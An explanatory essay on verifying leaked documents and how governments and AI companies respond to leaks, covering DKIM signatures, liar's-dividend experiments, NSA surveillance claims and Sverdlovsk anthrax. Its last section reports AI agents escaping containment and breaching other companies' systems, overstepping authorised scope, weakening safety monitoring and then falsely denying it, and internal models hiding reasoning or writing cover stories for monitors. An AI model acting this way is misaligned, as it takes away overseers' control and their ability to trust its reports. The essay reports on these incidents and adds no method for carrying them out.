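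Metadata is information that a computer stores with a file, such as its author, its creation date and the program that produced it. It can expose a careless forger, for example one who dates a letter 2005 but writes it with software released in 2012. In June 2016 a hacker calling himself Guccifer 2.0 released documents from the Democratic Party. The metadata in some of them listed the last person to edit them as "Felix Edmundovich", written in Russian letters. These are the first names of the founder of the Soviet secret police. The metadata showed that someone else had handled the files, but it was weaker evidence of who that person was, because anyone can type a false name into metadata. Ordinary copying can also change the dates in genuine files.

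Emails sometimes carry much stronger evidence of authenticity, a digital signature called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's mail server computes a hash of the text and of details such as the sender and subject, signs it with a secret key, and attaches the signature to the message. Anyone with the complete email file can check the signature using a matching public key that the organisation publishes. If a forger has changed one figure in the text, the check fails.

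In October 2016, WikiLeaks was publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some messages suggested that Donna Brazile, the acting head of the Democratic Party, had passed debate questions to the campaign. Asked about them on television, she said she had seen many doctored emails. Robert Graham, a security researcher, checked the signature on a message in the disputed exchange and found it valid. Brazile wrote the following year that sending the emails had been a mistake she would always regret.

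A valid digital signature on an email shows that a particular organisation's server sent it and that nobody has changed the signed parts. It does not show who wrote the email, whether it was truthful, or whether the leaker left out the next reply. Many genuine emails have no usable signature, because the sender's system didn't add one or because only a printout survives. Someone who steals the secret key can also sign forgeries. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that email companies should regularly publish their old secret keys, so that nobody could use signatures to authenticate years-old stolen emails. This would protect the privacy of people whose emails are stolen, but it would also make it easier for officials to disown genuine emails.

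The dispute over a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden shows how these methods work together. In October 2020, after the New York Post published emails from the laptop, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story had the "classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. In 2022, two security experts examined a copy of the drive for the Washington Post. They authenticated nearly 22,000 emails using cryptographic signatures but could not verify most of the other data, partly because people had opened the drive and added files to it over the years. A large part of the material was therefore genuine, but the poor chain of custody was a fair reason to be careful about the rest.

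Reporters also compare a document with facts they can confirm elsewhere, such as the dates of meetings or the names of junior staff. Accurate details that were not public when the document leaked are much stronger evidence that it is real than public ones, which a forger could have copied. Several claims in the Killian memos agreed with official records, which helped persuade CBS that the memos were real.

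Finally, experts can examine the typeface, the signature or the technical content, but their opinion depends on what they are given. The examiner CBS relied on most had studied the signatures, but a forger can copy a real signature onto a false memo. Handwriting experts judged the Hitler diaries genuine after comparing them with samples that came partly from the same forger. Chemists at the German federal archives and police laboratories later exposed the forgery by finding materials that manufacturers began using only after the war.

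The government that wrote a document could confirm most quickly whether it is real, but asking can expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept, a news website, showed the government a copy of a leaked NSA report to verify it. Investigators noticed creases suggesting that the report had been printed. They found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer. She went to prison. Plain text, such as a transcript of a chatbot conversation, is among the hardest things to authenticate because anyone can type it.

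### The liar's dividend in experiments

False claims that a document is forged can succeed even when authentication would refute them, because most people never see the evidence. American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. They predicted that as the public learned about deepfakes, liars would find it easier to dismiss real recordings.

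Officials were already dismissing evidence as fake in 2017, without mentioning AI. That year the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, responded to an Amnesty International report on his government by saying "You can forge anything these days". Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, answered a question about police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos" from 2012. Old pictures may well have been circulating, but that was not evidence against the genuine ones.

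*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such claims in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript of the remark, and in two of the experiments others watched a video of it. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no reply from the politician or an invented one that called the story false.

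The false replies came in two versions. One stressed uncertainty, and Williamson gives its message in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to loyal supporters. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues combined these answers into one score.

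The table shows how much that score changed compared with no reply in the two experiments that used both text and video. Changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| False reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
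| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of people who read the transcript and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The claims also worked on members of the rival party. Across the text experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the rival party.

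The claims were much less effective against video, probably because people find it harder to doubt what they have seen. But the comparison was not perfectly even, because politicians accused of a remark in text said that the story was false, whereas those caught on video had to say that someone had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate accusation. The claims worked against video only once, just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling may have been unusually strong. All of this happened before convincing AI video became easy to make, so the claims may work better against video now than they did in 2021.

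Another experiment compared the uncertainty reply with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty reply earned 0.10 more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, though the second difference could be due to chance. This matters for the idea of a liar's dividend because, if a plain denial works about as well, politicians may be gaining from denial in general, and the public's fear of fakes may add little. Schiff and colleagues raise the possibility that this fear now makes plain denials more effective too, but their experiment could not test that.

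It is also unclear whether people who supported the politician stopped believing the story. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief compared with silence. The last one used a more direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to about 36 percent. Some people may have believed the story and admired the politician for fighting back.

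In one experiment, a fact-check seemed to remove the small advantage a politician gained from a false claim. Participants who read a statement rejecting the claim supported the politician no more than if the politician had said nothing. However, the claim had raised support by only 0.08 in that comparison, barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little advantage to remove.

These experiments tested politicians' scandals, so their results may not hold for leaked state secrets. Most leaked documents are text, the format in which false claims worked best. But participants read a short transcript without the name of a news organisation, whereas readers of a leak may see pages of the document and learn that experts have checked it. Voters also have some idea of whether a politician is likely to make an offensive remark, but few can judge whether a secret programme exists. They might therefore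 rely more on the government's word, or trust it less because it has an obvious reason to hide the programme. The politicians' replies also came only once, immediately after the scandal, but a government can repeat its claim for months, and reporters can keep producing evidence against it.

### Blaming AI

By 2025 officials could blame AI for awkward footage almost routinely. On 2 September that year, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing objects out of an upper White House window. His press office had already told Time magazine that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump said it was probably AI-generated, saying that the windows were sealed. He then said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

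The same day, Trump released footage of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had produced the video and described the explosion as almost cartoonish. Reuters reported that its initial checks had found no signs of manipulation. American officials later discussed the strike at length with Congress, including a second attack that killed survivors. Both videos show how little effort the accusation takes, although neither was a leak of secret documents. Ñáñez did not have to explain who had made a fake or how, but answering him took work by news organisations and later official testimony.

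People can also suggest that a leak may be fake, without firmly claiming it, and offer another defence in case it is real. In October 2025 Politico published private text messages in which Paul Ingrassia, Trump's nominee to lead a federal office that protects whistleblowers, appeared to say that he had "a Nazi streak". His lawyer would not confirm that the messages were real, and said that authenticating leaked messages was extremely difficult in the age of AI. He added that even if they were real, they were obviously satirical. Republican senators were unwilling to support Ingrassia, and he withdrew from his confirmation hearing the next day.

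## Admitting the document and disputing what it means

A government can stop disputing that a leaked document is genuine and argue instead that people have misunderstood it. Ingrassia's lawyer similarly argued that the text messages, if real, were satire. Authenticating a document can't settle what it means, because that often depends on other papers, which the government still holds.

In June 2013, James Cole, the US deputy attorney general, told a House hearing that the court order published by the Guardian was the shorter of two. The longer one, which nobody had published, set out who could search the telephone records and under what conditions. Cole was right, but the public had to take his word for what was in the longer order until the government declassified a version of it six weeks later.

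Officials tend to supply the missing context by saying that a finding is preliminary, that a programme is lawful and closely supervised, that it does little harm, or that it does a lot of good. (An AI company could say that a leaked safety test put its model in an artificial situation.) Any of these claims can be true, but checking them may require seeing secret court rulings or case files, or visiting a place that outsiders can't enter.

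### "Only metadata"

Officials began explaining the Verizon order almost as soon as the Guardian published it. In Reuters' *USA: Obama administration defends collecting Verizon phone records*, an administration official would not specifically confirm the report but stressed that the order covered details such as telephone numbers and the length of calls, not subscribers' identities or what they said. The official also called the records "a critical tool" against terrorism. Dianne Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in *Feinstein, Chambliss Statement on NSA Phone Records Program* (2013) that the law authorised the government to collect such "metadata". On 7 June President Obama assured Americans that "nobody is listening to your telephone calls", as *Obama defends phone data collection program* (2013) reports.

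Officials accurately described the phone records programme that Clapper had denied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could read the classified files, confirmed this in January 2014 and added that the NSA filtered out data on the location of mobile phones. But the board disagreed that the harm to privacy was small. If someone calls an HIV testing service, then a doctor and then a health insurer within an hour, the records reveal a good deal even if nobody listens to the calls. Five years of such records can show a person's relationships and habits.

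The government could hardly deny that the records could reveal people's connections, because its case for the programme depended on it. In a paper it issued in August 2013, it argued that "sophisticated analytic tools" could find such connections. The same tools could map the contacts of people who had nothing to do with terrorism.

Two of the board's five members thought the majority had exaggerated the danger. One, Elisebeth Collins Cook, pointed out that the NSA did not receive subscribers' names with the records and that its staff had looked at less than 0.0001 percent of individuals' information. This is a fair description of the agency's behavior, and the majority had seen no evidence that anyone was using the records to harass or blackmail people. But the majority also worried about what a future government might do with the same database, and calling the records "only metadata" does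 not address that worry.

The claim that the programme was lawful and supervised was also partly true. At least fifteen federal judges had approved it, as Cook noted. But the surveillance court heard only the government's side, and until August 2013 none of its judges had written an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme. The first such opinion came seven years after the first approval and almost three months after the leak.

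The board's majority found four problems with the legal argument. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. The law required records to be "relevant", a word that means very little if it covers every call in the country. The law applied to records a company already had, but the telephone companies had to deliver new ones every day. It also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Rachel Brand, the other dissenting member, thought the government's reading was reasonable and wanted to leave the question to the courts.

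Supervision had not prevented serious mistakes either. Senator Patrick Leahy said at a hearing in October 2013 that the NSA had regularly searched the database without meeting the standard the court had set. But the government had itself reported its violations to the court before any leak, and the board found no significant intentional misuse.

### The 54 success stories

Outsiders found it much harder to check the programme's benefits. On 18 June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee that the telephone programme and the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702 had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events since the September 2001 attacks. Officials described four cases in public, and Alexander said revealing the rest would help enemies avoid detection.

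Alexander also said that Section 702 had contributed to more than 90 percent of the cases. But anyone who remembered only the total would have credited the telephone programme with successes that were due mostly to Section 702.

The intelligence agencies' final list of 54 events looked less impressive when senators asked about it. Leahy complained at an October hearing that officials kept presenting the list as 54 thwarted plots. In the record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018), Alexander agrees that not all of them were plots and that only 13 had some connection with the United States. He adds that the agencies had used the telephone records in 12. Leahy recalled Alexander's deputy testifying that bulk collection had been essential in only one case, while Alexander thought the deputy had said two.

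The board asked what the telephone records had contributed to each of the 12 cases, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular records from telephone companies. The table shows the board's count, and a case can appear more than once.

| What the telephone records did | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
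| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank leads in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

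The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. At the June hearing, an FBI official said that the telephone programme had provided a previously unknown number for one of the conspirators, Adis Medunjanin. This was true, but listeners would have needed the case file to see how little the number had mattered. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his connection to the plot, which investigators had discovered by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. In those emails, the plotter Najibullah Zazi asked how to mix explosives. Zazi abandoned the plot after learning that the authorities were watching him, and agents did not arrest Medunjanin until four months later.

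The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking. A jury convicted Moalin and three other men in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. They had not planned an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and the board thought the bureau might well have found him without the NSA's tip.

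Officials also argued that the programme was valuable even if it had stopped nothing. At the October hearing, Clapper proposed a "peace of mind metric", saying that after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 the records had helped the agencies check whether there was a second plot against New York. Brand compared the records' past use with their possible use in a future emergency, when it could be critical to search several companies' records quickly. Intelligence officials had told Congress that the programme could have located one of the September 2001 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who was phoning an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board's majority answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies who was calling it.

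Brand's argument is reasonable, since seven quiet years do not prove that a precaution is useless. But Alexander made a different argument in June 2013, when he said the programmes had already helped prevent attacks.

### The early assessment of the strikes on Iran

The leaked assessment of the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 was easier to dispute than a court order, because it was provisional and the analysts expected to revise it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts found that the entrance to the Fordo enrichment plant had collapsed but the underground structure had survived, according to Fortune (2025). Three people familiar with the report said the analysts thought Iran could restart its nuclear programme within months, and The New Daily (2025) reports that one of them put it at one to two months. The assessment also found that the strikes had destroyed little nuclear material.

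The White House rejected the assessment but acknowledged to CNN that it existed, The Daily Beast reports. Officials could then use the analysts' caveats to discredit the finding. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stressed at a briefing on 26 June that the report was "low confidence", according to Axios' *Trump administration scolds reporters on Iran strike coverage* (2025). In intelligence reports, this phrase means the evidence is thin, fragmentary or doubtful.

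Readers without access to the report and its sources couldn't judge how thin the evidence was or which of two accounts of it was more accurate. Fox News noted that CNN, which relied on seven people briefed on the report, said the report's findings came from a damage assessment by US Central Command. Several former intelligence officers told the Washington Free Beacon that the analysts had probably believed deceptive messages from Iranians who knew Americans were listening.

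The administration also cited evidence from outside the American government, some of it strong. The White House press release of 25 June included a statement from Israel's Atomic Energy Commission that the strikes had made Fordo inoperable and set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by many years. Even an Iranian spokesman conceded that the country's nuclear installations were "badly damaged".

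These statements support heavy damage more than "total obliteration". The Israeli commission said the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material, but whether Iran still had its enriched uranium was in dispute. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges, but he based this on the force of the explosions, not on an inspection. Karoline Leavitt reasoned in the same way when she said everyone knew what fourteen 30,000-pound bombs would do, although American intelligence officials had warned before the strike that the underground part of Fordo might survive.

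By 26 June Hegseth was citing CIA, Israeli and international reports that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, left it to the intelligence agencies to assess the damage.

Later evidence did not fully support either side. At the end of June Grossi said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, and probably closer to two. His estimate was much longer than the one in the leaked assessment, so officials had been right to call the assessment preliminary. But it also implied that the programme could recover, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the strikes had destroyed it. In November 2025 the IAEA still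 could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. No public inspection had settled the dispute by 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners, began dying of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology laboratory. By early 1980, Russian émigré publications in West Germany were reporting a deadly germ accident, and in March the American government asked Moscow to explain. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so if the anthrax had escaped from a military site, that might expose a serious violation.

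The émigré press had no secret document that anyone could authenticate, but Soviet officials replied as American officials had, accepting that there had been an outbreak but disputing its cause. Guillemin's *Anthrax* investigates their claim that 64 people died after eating contaminated black-market meat. American intelligence agencies thought the victims had inhaled spores from the laboratory, but much of their evidence was secret too.

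Some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax naturally, and people can catch it from infected animals. In 1988 Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States to present their findings. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to investigate in person, thought their explanation fit what scientists knew about the disease. There was already some reason for doubt. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that natural anthrax almost always infects the skin and that the intestinal form is rare. But an intestinal outbreak was still possible, and no foreigner could examine the bodies.

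In May 1992, the year after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. He gave no details, and the general who led his committee on biological and chemical disarmament still doubted that the military was responsible.

Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers began work in the city that June. They interviewed local doctors and visited cemeteries, according to Infection Control Today. They also spoke to survivors and victims' families and obtained public health records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden autopsy notes and tissue samples from the KGB, the Soviet security service. The samples showed severe bleeding in the chest lymph nodes, a sign that the victims had breathed in the spores. Many of the bodies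 also had damaged intestines, which alone would have fitted the story about meat, but anthrax can also reach the intestines through the blood.

The other decisive evidence was a map of where victims had been living and working in early April 1979. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most of them had been in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern, because it could have made people ill wherever traders sold it.

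The map could not show what the laboratory had been making or how the spores escaped. According to a later account, workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, so the machines blew out spores for several hours.

Soviet officials were much closer to the truth about the number of deaths than about the cause. The researchers counted 68 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994), while one published report had put the toll as high as a thousand. The leaked story was right about the laboratory but greatly overstated the number of deaths.

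It took fifteen years to establish the cause, mainly because the Soviet state controlled both the city and the records. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital files. The truth came out because the Soviet Union, which had concealed it, collapsed, and because two doctors had disobeyed the authorities.

### Who could check the official account

| Official account | Who could check it | How soon | With what evidence |
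|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance had helped stop dozens of plots | A board with access to classified files | About seven months after the claim | The files on 12 cases |
| The strikes obliterated Iran's nuclear programme | International inspectors, if Iran let them in | Still unsettled eight months after the strikes | Satellite images and secret intelligence, but no public inspection underground |
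| Contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak | Foreign and local scientists, after the Soviet collapse | 13 to 15 years after the outbreak | Hidden autopsy samples, interviews, livestock deaths and wind records |

The fastest check, by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, depended partly on luck. Congress had made the board an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the first Snowden story.

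When the files are secret, the public must also trust the reviewers, who may disagree. Board members Brand and Cook thought the telephone records were more valuable than the majority did. In the Sverdlovsk case, by contrast, other researchers could examine the tissue samples themselves, and scientists later recovered the anthrax genome from autopsy specimens. Claims about Iran were harder still to check because a hostile government controlled the sites, so even American officials could not simply inspect them.

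Sometimes the official interpretation of a leaked document is right. In June 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was tapping directly into the servers of large internet companies under a programme called PRISM. The report drew on a genuine NSA slide that described collection "directly from the servers". Alexander told the House committee that the NSA did not take data from the servers unilaterally, and that the law compelled the companies to provide it. The board investigated that programme too, and its report of July 2014 largely supported his account. The board found that the government sent a company specific identifiers, such as email addresses, and the company had to hand over the messages sent to or from them.

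## How AI companies and governments have answered AI leaks

Most secrets about AI belong to companies, so when one gets out, a company spokesperson usually has to answer first. Governments have become involved more recently, mainly because American officials now examine AI models in private. Several of the best-known revelations were published by the companies themselves or pieced together by outside researchers from public websites, rather than leaked.

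### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a passage saying that the agreement barred them from even acknowledging that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

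Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the report and apologised, but said he "did not know this was happening and I should have". He also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as Business Insider reported. Four days later Vox published leaked company documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that he did know. Vox also found two cases in which people had seven days to choose between their money and their freedom to speak before the exit papers expired.

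Altman's signature shows that he approved papers giving the company this power, but not that he had read the clause or knew that staff were using it as a threat. Claims about what someone knew are very hard to disprove, as with Clapper's testimony, but the second set of documents made Altman's much less believable.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which is a reason to treat his opinion of Altman with some care.

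### What OpenAI's agents did on other people's systems

In July 2026 several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The American government's first public response was mild. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared these reports with what the company still had not disclosed. OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

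Nine days later, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported another episode. OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Without any leaked material, the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

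In its defence, the company also pointed to three earlier publications about agents using the internet in unintended ways, and said it had considered the wiki incident similar to the examples it had shared, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI had not hidden the general problem, but nobody could learn from a general warning that a particular website had filled up with machine-written posts. According to CTech, OpenAI did not immediately say what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited until after a news report to discuss it. Within days, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the problem went well beyond one wiki.

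OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. By 16 October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

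Some of these voluntary disclosures were franker than most replies to leaks. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

A company still chooses which cases to publish and how much to say about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR warned that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes the incidents hard to grade. The totals therefore reveal more about each company's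 publishing habits than about whose agents behave worse.

Voluntary disclosure can also come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia was the victim and had no secret to protect, so it could accept the facts and blame the company.

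### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

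Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal specific reasons. She said the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but more deceptive than the previous model, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

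The Journal's story may not have come from a leak. It relies largely on an interview with a named official, and companies often give a newspaper an announcement in the hope that it will explain it sympathetically. If the Journal already had the story from researchers, confirming it did OpenAI little harm. If not, OpenAI volunteered damaging evidence about its own model that outsiders could hardly have obtained. Either way, the explanation also made the company look responsible, because it had found the fault and acted on it.

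A government could answer a leaked test result in a similar way. But readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of how serious the faults were, because they could not use the model themselves.

### Employees' fears about internal models

Two months later, on 24 November, Axios published a report that was much more clearly a leak. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful models, which only the companies use, could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

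Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought such problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

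An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

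Neither company disputed the report or attacked the people behind it, but neither said whether its models had deceived their monitors. A company could have issued either statement whether or not its models were under control, so by the odds rule the replies should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the central claim is true. They are more likely to affect whom readers blame, because they present each company as already taking the problem seriously.

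The companies would have found a flat denial awkward, because they and their staff had been saying similar things in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". According to Fortune, OpenAI had reported that in tests of its Astra model, the chain of thought had become substantially less useful for revealing misbehaviour.

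Axios named no sources and published no test results or internal documents, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Employees who are especially frightened may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that serious people inside both companies were worried, but weaker evidence of exactly what the models did.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

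The most elaborate official reply so far concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. In July 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published some of its research on the subject. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use at the time.

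Other findings stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations had begun in the summer.

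On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

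Faisal (2026) reported in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor either company had confirmed or denied the request as of 4 December. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that while testing unreleased models the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but they did not mention a pause.

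The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who was blunter: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." Officials had an honest reason to sound reassuring, because the week's warnings had confused even security experts, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had lost more than 20 percent of its value.

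The companies and the government confirmed the weaknesses and supplied context for them, but refused to confirm the request to pause. Their public statements hinted at the request. The joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it. On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman defended the government's right to decide how such research proceeds and who may see the results.

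The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond when Reuters asked about further restrictions, and that OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all three had.

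American records law would probably treat the two secrets differently as well. The NSA has publicly acknowledged that companies told it about the discoveries, so it would struggle to deny having any records of them. But it could probably still give a Glomar response to someone who asked for records of a request to pause, because neither Altman's remarks nor anonymous sources count as official acknowledgment.

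Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend because describing them might help someone repeat the attack, and intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work. Silence about the pause is harder to defend. Confirming it might reveal to rivals how close the NSA thought the companies were to a breakthrough, but the agency's public warning had already revealed a good deal.

Silence also makes the policy harder to debate. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive research and to demand the first look at important findings. Critics could object that the companies employ researchers from many countries, who might have to abandon their own work, while foreign laboratories could carry on. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (quoted in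 Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). He also doubted that an agency that both breaks and protects codes could be trusted with the results.

### Private testing and a public "hoax"

The request to pause seems to have been part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet. He names no source for these claims and no model that the government stopped, and he generally approves of the administration's approach. CBS News had reported in September that the White House had an unpublished framework for testing models.

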